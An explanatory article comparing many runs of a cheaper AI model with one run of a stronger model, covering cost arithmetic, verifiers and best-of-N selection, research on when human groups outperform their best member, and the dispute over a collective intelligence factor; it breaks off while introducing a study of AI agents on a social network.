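# Whether many copies of a weaker AI model outperform one stronger model

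## What is being compared, and what counts as outperforming?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come in several strengths and at very different prices. Someone with a fixed budget can buy one run of a strong model or many runs of a weaker, cheaper one. The many runs sometimes do better, depending on the task, whether anyone can pick out a good answer among many bad ones, and whether the runs improve or worsen one another's answers. The result also depends on what the comparison holds equal and what counts as doing better.

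### One bug, and the words for fixing it

Suppose a programmer wants an AI model to fix a bug in a calendar program that shows weekly meetings an hour late after the clocks change. The program comes with a test suite of a few hundred small automatic checks, three of which currently fail.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed and that a computer uses to continue a text one token at a time. A token is about four characters of English, according to *Pricing*, the price list of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and companies bill by the token. A copy is one separate run of a model. Ten copies share the same weights, but each picks its next token partly at random, so one copy may trace a calendar bug to the time-zone table and another to the code that repeats meetings. The programmer can also give them different instructions. An agent is a run that works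 in steps, for minutes or for days. It opens files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again.

The test suite is a verifier, a procedure that scores or accepts a candidate answer. A proof checker is a stricter verifier for mathematical proofs, since a test suite can pass a fix that breaks something nobody thought to test. With a verifier, the simplest way to use many copies is best-of-N, which runs N independent attempts and keeps the one that scores highest. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the average is 5.4 for a single run and 7.1 for the better of two, and the best of all five is 9. The gain comes entirely from selection, since no individual run improved.

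Without a verifier, one way to choose among the copies' answers is a majority vote, which takes the answer that most copies give. This works for questions with numerical answers but works poorly for bug fixes, because two correct fixes rarely match line for line. Researchers therefore also report coverage, the share of problems that at least one of a given number of attempts solves. Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which attempt was correct, so high coverage is only useful to someone who has a verifier.

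A team is several agents that work on one task and exchange information. In the flat teams that Wang and colleagues mainly study, each agent has its own workspace, all of them can read and write on a shared forum, and nobody assigns the work. Other teams have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, hands out the parts and collects the results. For the calendar bug, it might assign one agent to reproduce the fault, another to search the history of the clock code and a third to write new tests. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, that the model can coordinate hundreds of such subagents, or even more than a thousand. A group of this kind with dozens of agents or more is a swarm. If the orchestrator is a strong model and its workers are weak ones, the swarm is not a clean test of quantity against quality, because the strong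 model decided how to divide the task.

"Weaker" and "stronger" rank models by what a single run achieves on the tasks in question, and the ranking depends on the task and the date. In October 2025, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* that its new small model coded about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model five months earlier, at a third of the cost. The small model was also better at operating a computer.

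### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose that one run of the strong model costs $10 and one run of the weak model costs $1. The strong model fixes the calendar bug in 50% of its runs, and the weak model in 5%. Suppose also that the tests identify correct fixes and that the runs are independent. Then N runs that each succeed with probability p produce at least one fix with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. These hypothetical numbers show how the winner can change while the models stay the same.

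| Comparison | Weaker model | Stronger model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on cost | 100 runs, $100: 99.4% | 1 run, $10: 50% | Weaker |
| Equal cost | 10 runs, $10: 40% | 1 run, $10: 50% | Stronger |
| Equal number of runs | 10 runs, $10: 40% | 10 runs, $100: 99.9% | Stronger |

The rows matter to different people. Someone who cannot get the strong model, because its maker restricts access or has not released it, needs the first row to see whether the weak model can match it at any cost. A customer choosing between two products by price needs the second. The third matters to a company that owns both models and could run either in bulk, and it isolates what the better model contributes when the number of runs is the same. A headline that "many small models beat a big one" is often true of the first row, but that does not make it true of the other two.

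At equal cost, the weak model in this example matches the strong one when it succeeds in about 6.7% of its runs, because ten such runs have a 50% chance of producing at least one success. The weak model does better at every budget if its success rate is higher than that, and the strong model does better if it is lower.

Assuming that runs succeed or fail independently favors the many copies. An average success rate of 5% over many bugs could mean that each run has a 5% chance of fixing any given bug, or that every run fixes the same 5% of bugs, in which case a hundred copies fix no more than one. Copies of one model share their weights, so real cases lie somewhere between these two.

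Many tasks are graded by degree rather than pass or fail, such as by how fast a repaired program runs. For these, Wang and colleagues use a simple statistical model. If the scores of single runs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N runs scores on average μ plus σ times a factor that grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N). Suppose the strong model costs ten times as much per run and its scores have the same spread. If the budget covers ten weak runs or one strong one, the strong model's mean must be about 1.5σ higher than the weak model's for it to win. If the budget covers 200 weak runs or 20 strong ones, Wang and colleagues calculate that 0.88σ is enough. A higher mean raises the best score by the same amount at every budget, while the 200th weak run adds almost nothing. A bigger budget therefore tends to favour the more expensive model on graded tasks,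 provided that its scores vary as much from run to run as the weaker model's. If they barely vary, extra runs of it add little.

The tenfold price difference was realistic until recently. In Anthropic's price list of October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cost exactly a tenth of that. Small models then became much cheaper. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* on 7 October that the next Haiku cost $0.10 and $0.50. Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40, costs 80 times as much per token. OpenAI's price range is even wider. Its flagship is listed at $10 and $50 on *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the reseller OpenRouter. That is 100 times the price that Franzen (2026) gives in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* for GPT-6 Luna, the company's cheapest new model. At a ratio of 80 to one, the weak model in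 the table would get 80 runs for the price of one strong run and fix the bug 98% of the time, which would change the winner of the second row even though neither model had improved.

But the price of a run depends on more than the price per token. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 for the same drawing at several effort settings, which control how long the model reasons before it answers. The drawing cost 0.09 cents at the lowest setting and 3.4 cents at the highest, a factor of 36. Haiku 5.5 also costs five times as much per token for prompts beyond 100,000 tokens, which cuts the price ratio between Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 from 80 to 16. Anthropic also charges a fee that is the same for every model, $0.08 an hour on top of tokens for agents that run on its servers. Its price list gives the example of a one-hour coding session with 50,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output. Such a session would cost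 $1.08 with Fable 5.2 and about 9 cents with Haiku 5.5, a ratio of 12.

Equal dollars need not mean equal computation either. Wang and colleagues priced their weaker model by the GPU time it used and the stronger one by its token price, which includes any profit margin for the seller. A claim that a cheaper model won "at equal cost" therefore depends on how the researchers calculated cost.

### What there is to win

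*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), draws a comparison with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. With a little refinement, the comparison also applies to copies of a model.

Doing more tasks is the easy case. If the calendar company has 500 open bugs, it can give each one to a separate copy of the model. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. The extra therapists don't improve the treatment each patient gets.

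Finishing one task sooner is harder, because the task has to split into parts that can be done at the same time. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only slightly sooner than one person, by however much the luckiest of them is quicker than the average. Ten agents working on the calendar bug are in much the same position if solving it means following a single chain of clues.

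Reliability on one task means getting it right nearly every time. Using many copies can improve reliability in two ways that AI Impacts describes for people: random errors tend to cancel when a group averages its estimates, and members of a group catch one another's wrong suggestions. A group can also be judged by its best single result. Someone who wants the fastest possible version of a program can discard ninety-nine failures and keep one success, so erratic copies do no harm beyond the cost of running them. A group of ten copies that produces one brilliant fix and nine broken ones does very well by this measure but badly on reliability, unless a verifier can find the brilliant one.

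The last way to outperform is to solve problems that the weaker model never solves alone. If one copy's chance of success, p, is zero, then the chance that at least one of N independent copies succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is also zero for any N. Any gain has to come from organising the copies, for example by cutting the problem into parts that single copies can manage or by passing partial results along. AI Impacts notes that a hospital treats many more kinds of illness than any one person in it could. But the hospital's staff trained in different specialties, while copies of one model all had the same training. It is also hard to establish that a model never solves a problem. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of failing a hundred times in a row, so a researcher who stops there may wrongly conclude that it can't succeed.

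### Can quantity stand in for quality?

The standard vocabulary comes from Bostrom's book, which describes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The reader's notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quote one of Bostrom's examples, a simulated brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words of EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, just as people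 can do tasks that other animals cannot.

No present team of models or company is a collective superintelligence in this sense. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says that, of the three forms, companies come closest to the collective one, but Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more powerful than today's human groups. The distinction between ways of being better still applies to today's models. Running many copies of a weak model increases collective capability, while using a stronger model mostly increases quality.

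Bostrom holds that the three forms differ in direct reach, meaning that each is especially good at different tasks. A collective does best when the work splits into parts that can proceed in parallel, and it improves when somebody adds members or organises them better. All three have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. One can also argue that quality reduces to quantity, because a patient clerk with enough paper could carry out any computation a better mind can, one step at a time. But the clerk might need longer than the age of the universe, so anyone with a budget has to ask how much quantity it takes to replace a given amount of quality, and whether they can afford it.

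Bostrom treats the gap between humans and other animals as a difference in quality of mind. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, argues that humans came to dominate chimpanzees because millions of humans accumulated culture and became far more capable collectively than any one of them, not because a single human was clever enough to take over the world. But Ngo also thinks that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of one mind develop together and fit each other closely. Groups have a compensating advantage, since people can change their rules for cooperating much more easily than they can change how a brain works.

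The answer matters for safety because many precautions apply to single models. Anthropic, for instance, passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to less capable models. That helps only as long as running a less capable model many times cannot match the stronger one. A swarm might also need different supervision from a single system that can do the same work. Ngo suggests that a swarm's members may be easier to understand, since they have to exchange messages in a common language, and harder to retrain, since it is difficult to tell which member was responsible for a joint result. Ngo finds it unclear whether people should prefer a swarm or a single system if the training were otherwise the same.

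## When do groups of people outperform their best member?

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for more than a century, and which do better depends heavily on the task. In 1972 the social psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how the members' efforts combine. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, work out the group's "potential" for each of Steiner's main types. A group's potential is what its members would achieve if they worked separately and somebody then combined their contributions in the best possible way.

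### What an extra member should add

In an additive task, such as pulling a rope, the members' efforts add up. Listing ideas is also additive, as long as nobody counts the same idea twice. If the members are equally able, doubling the group doubles its potential output.

A disjunctive task needs only one right answer, so a group can do at most as well as its best member. As with independent runs of a model, each added person helps less than the last. If each person independently has a 50% chance of solving a problem, a second person raises the group's chance to 75%, while a twenty-first raises it by less than one in a million.

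Whether a group realizes this potential depends on what psychologists call the eureka effect, in which people recognize the correct solution as soon as somebody proposes it. For AI agents, a verifier can identify the correct solution instead. Without one, a group can produce the right answer and still choose another. *The more the merrier?*, a study of people who worked on problems separately, found that large groups might not be preferable on complex problems whose right answer is hard to demonstrate.

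In a conjunctive task, every member has to succeed. A roped party of climbers moves at the speed of its slowest member, and each extra climber makes it more likely that the party includes a weak one. If ten climbers each have a 90% chance of getting past an overhang, the whole party has only a 35% chance. The party can improve its odds by dividing the work, such as by sending the strongest climbers ahead to fix ropes for the others.

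Software has both kinds of task. Only one agent needs to find the cause of the calendar bug. But suppose the company then rewrites the clock code in ten modules, and any bad module breaks the program. If agents get each module right 90% of the time, the program works 35% of the time, as with the climbers. If each module has its own reliable tests, however, two agents can write each module independently, and the company can keep a version that passes. Each module then works 99% of the time, and the program works 90% of the time.

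### Why groups fall short

Steiner called the gap between a group's potential and actual performance "process loss". The oldest evidence for it comes from rope-pulling experiments by Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, who found in 1913 that people pulled less on average as their group grew. In the figures textbooks usually quote, eight men together pulled about as hard as four men would have pulled separately.

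The men may have tried less hard in company, or they may have tried their best but pulled at slightly different moments. Alan Ingham and colleagues separated these explanations in 1974 by having a participant pull a rope with assistants who only pretended to pull. Because only the participant was pulling, any decline had to come from reduced effort, not bad timing. Participants did pull less hard than they did alone, but real groups declined more, which suggests that they lost coordination as well as effort. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck attribute Ringelmann's result mostly to poor coordination, while other psychologists cite the same experiment as evidence that reduced motivation was the more likely cause.

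Later work leaves little doubt that people try less hard in groups. In 1979 Bibb Latané and colleagues blindfolded students, gave them headphones that masked all noise and asked them to shout. The students shouted 82% as intensely as they did alone when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74% as intensely when they believed five others were. This is called social loafing, and it occurs when nobody can tell who contributed what. People also try less hard when their own effort seems to make little difference, or when they suspect that others are taking advantage of them.

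Groups lose output through poor coordination even when everyone is trying. People who brainstorm together almost always produce fewer ideas than the same number of people writing separate lists, and their ideas are no better on average. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced most of this loss to people having to take turns speaking.

Groups can also choose a wrong answer when one member has the right one. In 1954 Paul Torrance gave a problem to three-man US Air Force crews. A tenth of the crews failed to adopt the correct solution when the pilot had found it beforehand, compared with a third when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it. Groups also tend to prefer a wrong answer that most members support to a right one from a minority. This is a danger for any group that decides by majority, the method Condorcet's jury theorem covers.

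### The assembly bonus

In 1964 Barry Collins and Harold Guetzkow coined the term "assembly bonus" for group performance that exceeds the members' own. Psychologists have used the term to mean either that a group outperforms its most capable member or that it outperforms everything its members could contribute separately. The main dispute about the assembly bonus comes from confusing these two claims.

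Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black tested whether teams outscore their best member in *A realistic test of individual versus group consensus decision making* (1989). University students took a multiple-choice and true/false test alone, then immediately retook it in teams. Both scores counted toward their grades, so they had reason to try. Of 222 teams, 215 scored higher than their best member had alone.

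Scott Tindale and James Larson objected in 1992 that a team can outperform its best member without producing anything new. Suppose three students take a ten-question test. The first answers questions 1 to 7 correctly, the second 1 to 5 along with 8 and 9, and the third 1 to 6 along with 10. Each scores seven, and every question has been answered correctly by at least one of them. If the team scores eight, it has beaten its best member despite missing two questions that a member had answered correctly.

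Tindale and Larson therefore compared teams with a "truth wins" standard, which credits the team with every question that at least one member got right alone. They checked question by question and found that the teams never reached this standard. The courses are good evidence that people can pool what they know, but no evidence that discussion let them answer questions that no member had answered correctly alone. For AI teams the corresponding standard is coverage, which is much harder to reach than the score of the best single copy.

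In *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues had 760 students work alone or in groups of two to five to find which digit from 0 to 9 each of the letters A to J stood for. On each trial, they proposed a sum in letters, such as A + B, and received the answer in letters. They then guessed what one letter stood for and learned whether they were right. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, while pairs only matched the best of two.

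Picking the luckiest person cannot explain this gain, because the comparison already allowed for it. The problem suits groups, since each trial gives everyone the same new facts and a member can show the others why an inference fails. But groups of four and five did not do measurably better than groups of three. Laughlin and colleagues counted trials rather than hours of work, so their results don't show how much work the improvement took.

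*The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces* (LiCalzi and Surucu, 2012) gives mathematical conditions under which two people with limited abilities can together solve a disjunctive problem that neither could solve alone. It also shows that teaming up does not guarantee success. If every member's chance of solving a problem alone is zero, independent attempts will all fail, however many are made. Working together might still succeed, but only if one member can make progress where the other is stuck.

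### Can diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known argument for preferring a varied group to an able one, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, a problem solver is a fixed rule that takes a candidate solution and returns one that is at least as good. Solvers can take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them can improve the solution.

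Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution, that at least one solver in the pool can improve any solution that isn't the best, and that a single solver has the best average performance. They then draw solvers at random, with repeats allowed. They prove that, with probability one, there are group sizes at which a random group beats an equally large group of the top performers from a bigger random draw.

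*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how this works with a small example. The example has four possible solutions, and each solver's column gives the solution it returns from each starting point.

| Start (value) | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.50) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1.00) | d | d | d |

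Solver 1 is the best, with an average result of 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. But it gets stuck at b, and so does any number of copies of it. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d. A large random group almost certainly contains both and reaches d every time. If the bigger draw is large enough, its top performers are all copies of Solver 1, so the losing team in the theorem is a team of identical copies. Hong and Page call this an artifact of the simplified version they prove in the paper, and say that in a more general version the top performers are similar rather than identical.

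Hong and Page also ran a simulation. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12 and moved around a circle of 2,000 points with random values from 0 to 100, taking a step whenever it led to a higher value. Over 50 trials, groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.53 and groups of the ten best averaged 92.56. The solvers differed very little in ability, though. In the run that Hong and Page report in detail, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

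The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized nearly all of this in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Her counterexample, in which two solutions have equal value, shows that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. A further assumption fixes the theorem, but Thompson considers the fixed version trivial because a whole pool that always succeeds obviously does better than a best solver who sometimes fails.

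Thompson also argues that Hong and Page's theorem has nothing to do with hiring people. With a pool of six solvers, the proof compares roughly fifty random picks from the six with the best fifty of 10,000 picks from the same six. Because the picks can repeat a solver, an employer would need many copies of each applicant. Thompson reproduced the result of Hong and Page's simulation but attributed it to randomness, because groups that maximized their own measure of diversity did worse than typical random groups.

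Page replied in 2015 that the counterexample violated a condition in his book. Romaniega disputes this, because the book words the condition differently and omits several assumptions the theorem needs. The simulation has held up better. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated it on 1,000 random landscapes and found that nine random solvers beat the nine best in 97.6% of them. They also addressed the objection about randomness by building groups with as many different step lengths as possible. These groups beat the random ones, so the variety of methods does seem to matter.

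But the advantage of random groups depends on the problem. When the solutions' values were purely random, a solver that did well on one problem was no more likely than others to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers were just lucky. When Grim and colleagues made neighboring solutions more similar in value, so that a small improvement hinted at where to look next, the best solvers narrowly overtook the random ones. Giving all solvers a wider choice of step lengths put the random groups ahead again.

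*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* goes further, concluding from its own replication that the models don't reliably show when diversity beats ability. Research on people offers a rough guide. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier studies found that diversity matters more for estimating quantities, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical and mathematical problems. Much of the work companies give AI agents is of the second kind.

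### If the members are copies

The theorem's model assumes that a thousand copies of a solver do no better than one, so the theorem does not settle the case against copies. Romaniega imagines being able to create either the mathematician Terence Tao or a hundred Terence Taos to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Under Hong and Page's assumptions, the extra ninety-nine would be useless, because each would start from the last one's result and find nothing to add. A real hundred could divide the work or build on one another's drafts. Copies of a language model can do the same, although a blind spot they all share would still stop them.

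Even if taken at face value, the theorem gives little support for using many copies of a weak model. Its winning team is diverse, and many copies of one weak model have no obvious advantage in diversity over many copies of one strong model. The simulated solvers were also nearly equal in ability, whereas a model at a tenth of the price may be much less able than the stronger one. The result better supports combining different models, provided that they fail on different problems.

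### When sharing ends the search too early

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 problem solvers to study how information should travel within a group. Each solver had a candidate solution made of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depended on several of the others, so improving one part could make another worse, and there were many mediocre solutions that no single change could improve.

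In each round, a solver looked at the solutions of the solvers it was connected to and copied the best one if it was better than its own. Otherwise it tried changing one of its own choices and kept the change if it helped. When everyone could see everyone else, a good early solution spread through the group almost at once. The group improved quickly and then stopped, because all its members were searching near the same solution. When solvers could see only their two neighbors in a chain, good solutions spread slowly and the group did worse at first. But its members kept different solutions for longer, and the group ended up with a better solution than the fully connected group.

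The better arrangement therefore depends on how long the group has, and may also depend on how people actually behave. In Winter Mason and Duncan Watts's *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), groups of 16 people searched for the best spot on a hidden map, and the better-connected groups did better even on maps designed to favor slower communication. *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving* notes that most simulations of group problem solving assume perfect communication and solvers who always adopt a better solution when they see one. Its own simulations show that garbled messages and a preference for one's own solution can improve the group's result.

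A group's performance also depends on who talks to whom. In the simulations in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019), groups did best when neighbors had different abilities. But in the long run they did better when neighbors knew the same things, because the network as a whole then kept its variety for longer.

### From people to models

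Lazer and Friedman's warning applies to copies more directly than most of this research does, because their simulated solvers were already much like copies. They all followed the same rule and differed only in where they started and which other solvers they could see. An operator who lets a thousand copies read one another's first drafts may get a thousand variations on one early idea. Steiner's arithmetic also applies, but multiplying the chances is accurate only if the copies fail independently.

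Copies of a model have some of the same coordination problems as groups of people. They can all write at the same time, whereas people in a brainstorming session have to wait for their turn to speak. But somebody still has to read the copies' output and recognize the best of it, and a copy with the right answer can be outvoted as easily as a person can.

Whether social loafing carries over to AI models is harder to judge. People loaf because effort is unpleasant and nobody can trace their contribution, and a model has no obvious equivalent of that discomfort. But it learned from human writing, so it might behave differently when told that others are working on the same task, and the rope-pulling studies cannot show whether it does.

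The student teams' success depended most on differences in what their members knew. The members had attended to different parts of the course, so each could fill gaps in the others' knowledge. Ten copies of a model start with the same knowledge, so an operator who wants this kind of gain has to create the differences, for example by giving each copy different documents to read.

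## Is there a collective intelligence factor, and what would it show?

Steiner's types of task suggest that a group can be good at one kind of work and bad at another. Some psychologists believe that groups also have a general ability that helps them with nearly any task, like the general ability that IQ tests measure in individuals. They call it the collective intelligence factor, or c. In the best-known studies, c was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence. Psychologists still dispute this finding, and even if it is right, it doesn't show that a group can beat a stronger individual, so it doesn't establish that many weak AI models could replace one strong one.

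### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. He might have found the opposite, for example if practicing one skill left people less time for others.

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores are related, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variance (the differences between people's scores) in one test that the other predicts, so with a correlation of 0.5, each test predicts 25% of the variance in the other. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few underlying scores, called factors, that could account for the correlations between every pair of tests. On intelligence tests, the first factor usually accounts for 30–50% of the variance and later ones for much less. Psychologists call this first factor g, for general intelligence.

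Even weakly correlated tests can produce percentages like these. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the first factor accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the total variance. With five unrelated tests that is 20%, since each test makes up a fifth of the total. With five tests that correlate at 0.28, it is 42%, but this includes some variance that is specific to single tests. If only the variance the tests share is counted, the general factor accounts for 28% of the total. Researchers can therefore report quite different percentages for the same data.

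### The case for c

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) applied this method to 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments, planning a shopping trip and typing. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the second for 18%. In the second study, which had 152 groups, the figures were 44% and 20%. Counting only the variance that the tasks shared, the first factor accounted for 31% in the first study and 35% in the second.

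Some tasks correlated with c much more strongly than others. In the first study, the correlation was 0.86 for the visual puzzles but only 0.38 for brainstorming. Groups' brainstorming scores barely correlated with their typing scores (0.13).

Each of these groups also played checkers against a computer, a task not used to calculate c. Groups with a higher c did better (r = 0.52), while their members' average intelligence predicted performance only weakly (r = 0.18). Across both studies, c correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence (2% of the variance) and at 0.19 with the intelligence of the most intelligent member (4%).

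Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict c either, but three other things did. c was higher in groups whose members were more socially sensitive, which Woolley and colleagues measured by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes (r = 0.26). In the groups that wore badges to record who spoke, c was lower when a few people dominated the conversation (r = −0.41). c was also higher in groups with a larger share of women (r = 0.23), mostly because women scored higher on the eyes test.

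All three are correlations, so they don't show that making a group talk more equally would make it more capable. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* also notes that many people score near the top of the eyes test, which makes them hard to tell apart.

### The dispute over c

The first challenge, from Bates and Gupta (2017) in *Smart groups of smart people*, concerned the data. They tested 312 people in three studies and also found one large factor, but individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They argue that groups are smart because their members are, and that c isn't needed to explain the differences.

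Noisy tests can hide a real correlation, but noise can't explain most of the gap between the two teams' results. Suppose that half the variance in both IQ and c scores was measurement error. A measured correlation of 0.15 would then imply a true one of 0.30, or 9% of the variance, which is still far from 80%. The choice of tasks is a more likely reason. Bates and Gupta gave groups problems much like those in ordinary IQ tests, while Woolley and colleagues chose theirs from a classification of the things groups do, such as negotiating and generating ideas.

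Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, objected mainly to the statistics. They reanalyzed six samples from four studies, including the original two, and concluded that a general factor explained little of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Some correlations between tasks were close to zero or negative, and Credé and Howardson argued that members' individual effort and abilities could have inflated the rest. For instance, a group with one member who has stopped trying will do worse at everything, so a few such groups are enough to make scores on unrelated tasks correlate. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé says groups are too complex for one factor, and that leadership, communication and decision-making skills all matter.

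Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that Credé and Howardson had misread how strongly the tasks relate to the factor, and that the data don't support the idea that effort and ability inflated the correlations, but they agreed that the tests needed improvement. Part of this exchange is about what c means. Members' effort is one of c's causes if c is just a tendency to do well across tasks, but a rival explanation if c is supposed to be something a group has over and above its members.

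In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combined 19 samples with 1,359 groups. Of 171 correlations between group tasks, 163 were positive, so the basic pattern is fairly secure. The strength of the pattern depends on the method. The first factor averaged 43% of the total variance, but only 30% on a stricter measure, where some statisticians want at least 50%. An ordinary IQ test in one of the studies also reached only 30%, so this standard would count against g as well.

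Every attempt to reproduce c by researchers independent of Woolley's team failed at least partly, while every attempt by Woolley and affiliated co-authors succeeded. In 2014, for example, Engel and colleagues from the original team reported in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* that the first factor explained 49% of the variance in face-to-face groups and 41% in groups that communicated online. Two years later, independent researchers Barlow and Dennis found no general factor in groups that communicated by computer. But they used different tasks, and only a few of them, so the disagreement is weak evidence that either result was wrong.

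Rowe, Hattie and Hester also compared how well c and average IQ predict a group's performance on tasks outside the test. The correlation was 0.26 for c and only 0.06 for IQ. Taken alone, that favors c, but nearly all the data on c's predictions came from Woolley's team, and three earlier reviews had put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at about 0.28. Most of the studies also had fewer than the roughly 84 groups needed to reliably detect a correlation of 0.3. Rowe, Hattie and Hester advise organizations not to rely on c yet, although they don't think the case against it is firmly established either.

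*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021, with Woolley as a coauthor) is the largest study on the other side. It combines 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and finds strong support for a general factor. The way members worked together predicted c best, followed by their individual skill and then the group's composition. This gives members' ability a clearer role than the 2010 paper did. The large dataset largely removes the worry about small samples, but all 22 studies came from the same research program, so they aren't independent replications.

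*High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports a new experiment with 85 students in 29 groups. A two-factor model fit the data best, with one factor for solving unfamiliar problems and one for using existing knowledge, a distinction psychologists also draw for individuals. But that model scored only 0.83 on a common index of fit, below the usual minimum of 0.90, and the single-factor model scored 0.69. Both results are weak evidence because the sample had only 29 groups.

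None of Woolley's three predictors was significant in this experiment. The correlation for social sensitivity was 0.27, almost exactly what Woolley and colleagues had found, but with 29 groups a correlation must reach about 0.37 to be significant. The correlations for turn-taking and the share of women had the opposite sign from those in Woolley's 2010 study. Rowe, Hattie and Munro also found that members' average IQ correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on visual puzzles, which closely resembled part of the IQ test, but at only 0.24 with the group's total score. This helps explain why Bates and Gupta found a much stronger link to IQ than Woolley's team did.

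Woolley's team has since moved away from a simple single factor. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalyzed data from 22 studies, with the same totals of people and groups as in 2021, and found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning. The data are the same, so the change comes from the method. The result also leaves the status of c open. In the usual form of such a model, a general factor above the three explains why they correlate. But that factor has three adjustable links to fit three correlations, so it can nearly always match them, whether or not groups have a general ability.

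Reanalyzing the same scores is unlikely to settle how many factors there are. Independent researchers could resolve the disagreement about IQ more easily, by giving the same well-tested problems to people working alone and to several hundred groups.

### Why c can't show that groups beat individuals

Even a well-established c would compare groups only with other groups. If every group in Woolley and colleagues' data had scored 30 points lower on every task, the correlations, and therefore c, would be the same, because they depend only on how the groups differ from one another. But a person working alone who had scored below every group might now score above all of them.

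Groups could show a strong c without cooperating. If each group handed in its best member's answers, groups with very able members would do well on every task, and factor analysis would find a general factor. But no group would outperform its best member, so there would be no assembly bonus. Woolley and colleagues had 63 people work alone on an architectural design task that groups also did, but they used the results to compare how well IQ predicted the performance of individuals and groups, not to see which produced better designs.

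A 2012 experiment by Kosinski and colleagues, described by Rowe, Hattie and Hester, comes closer to the right comparison because it scores groups and individuals on the same scale. People took an IQ test alone. The researchers then formed artificial groups from them and counted the most common answer to each question as the group's answer. Individuals averaged an IQ of 122, and groups of twelve averaged 145. If the individual scores had the usual spread, the highest scorer in a group of twelve would average about 146. The vote therefore did roughly as well as the group's best member, without anyone having to know who that was.

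A large gap in ability could still matter despite the weak link between c and members' intelligence, because random groups have similar averages. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the standard deviation of the averages for random groups of three is less than 9. Woolley and colleagues' first study therefore compared groups of broadly similar ability, whereas a cheap AI model and an expensive one may be much further apart.

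### Tests on AI agents

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) defines collective intelligence as a group result that is better than the best member's own, a comparison that c leaves out. The researchers studied MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. They planted agents that looked like ordinary users, posted problems and left the other agents to respond.

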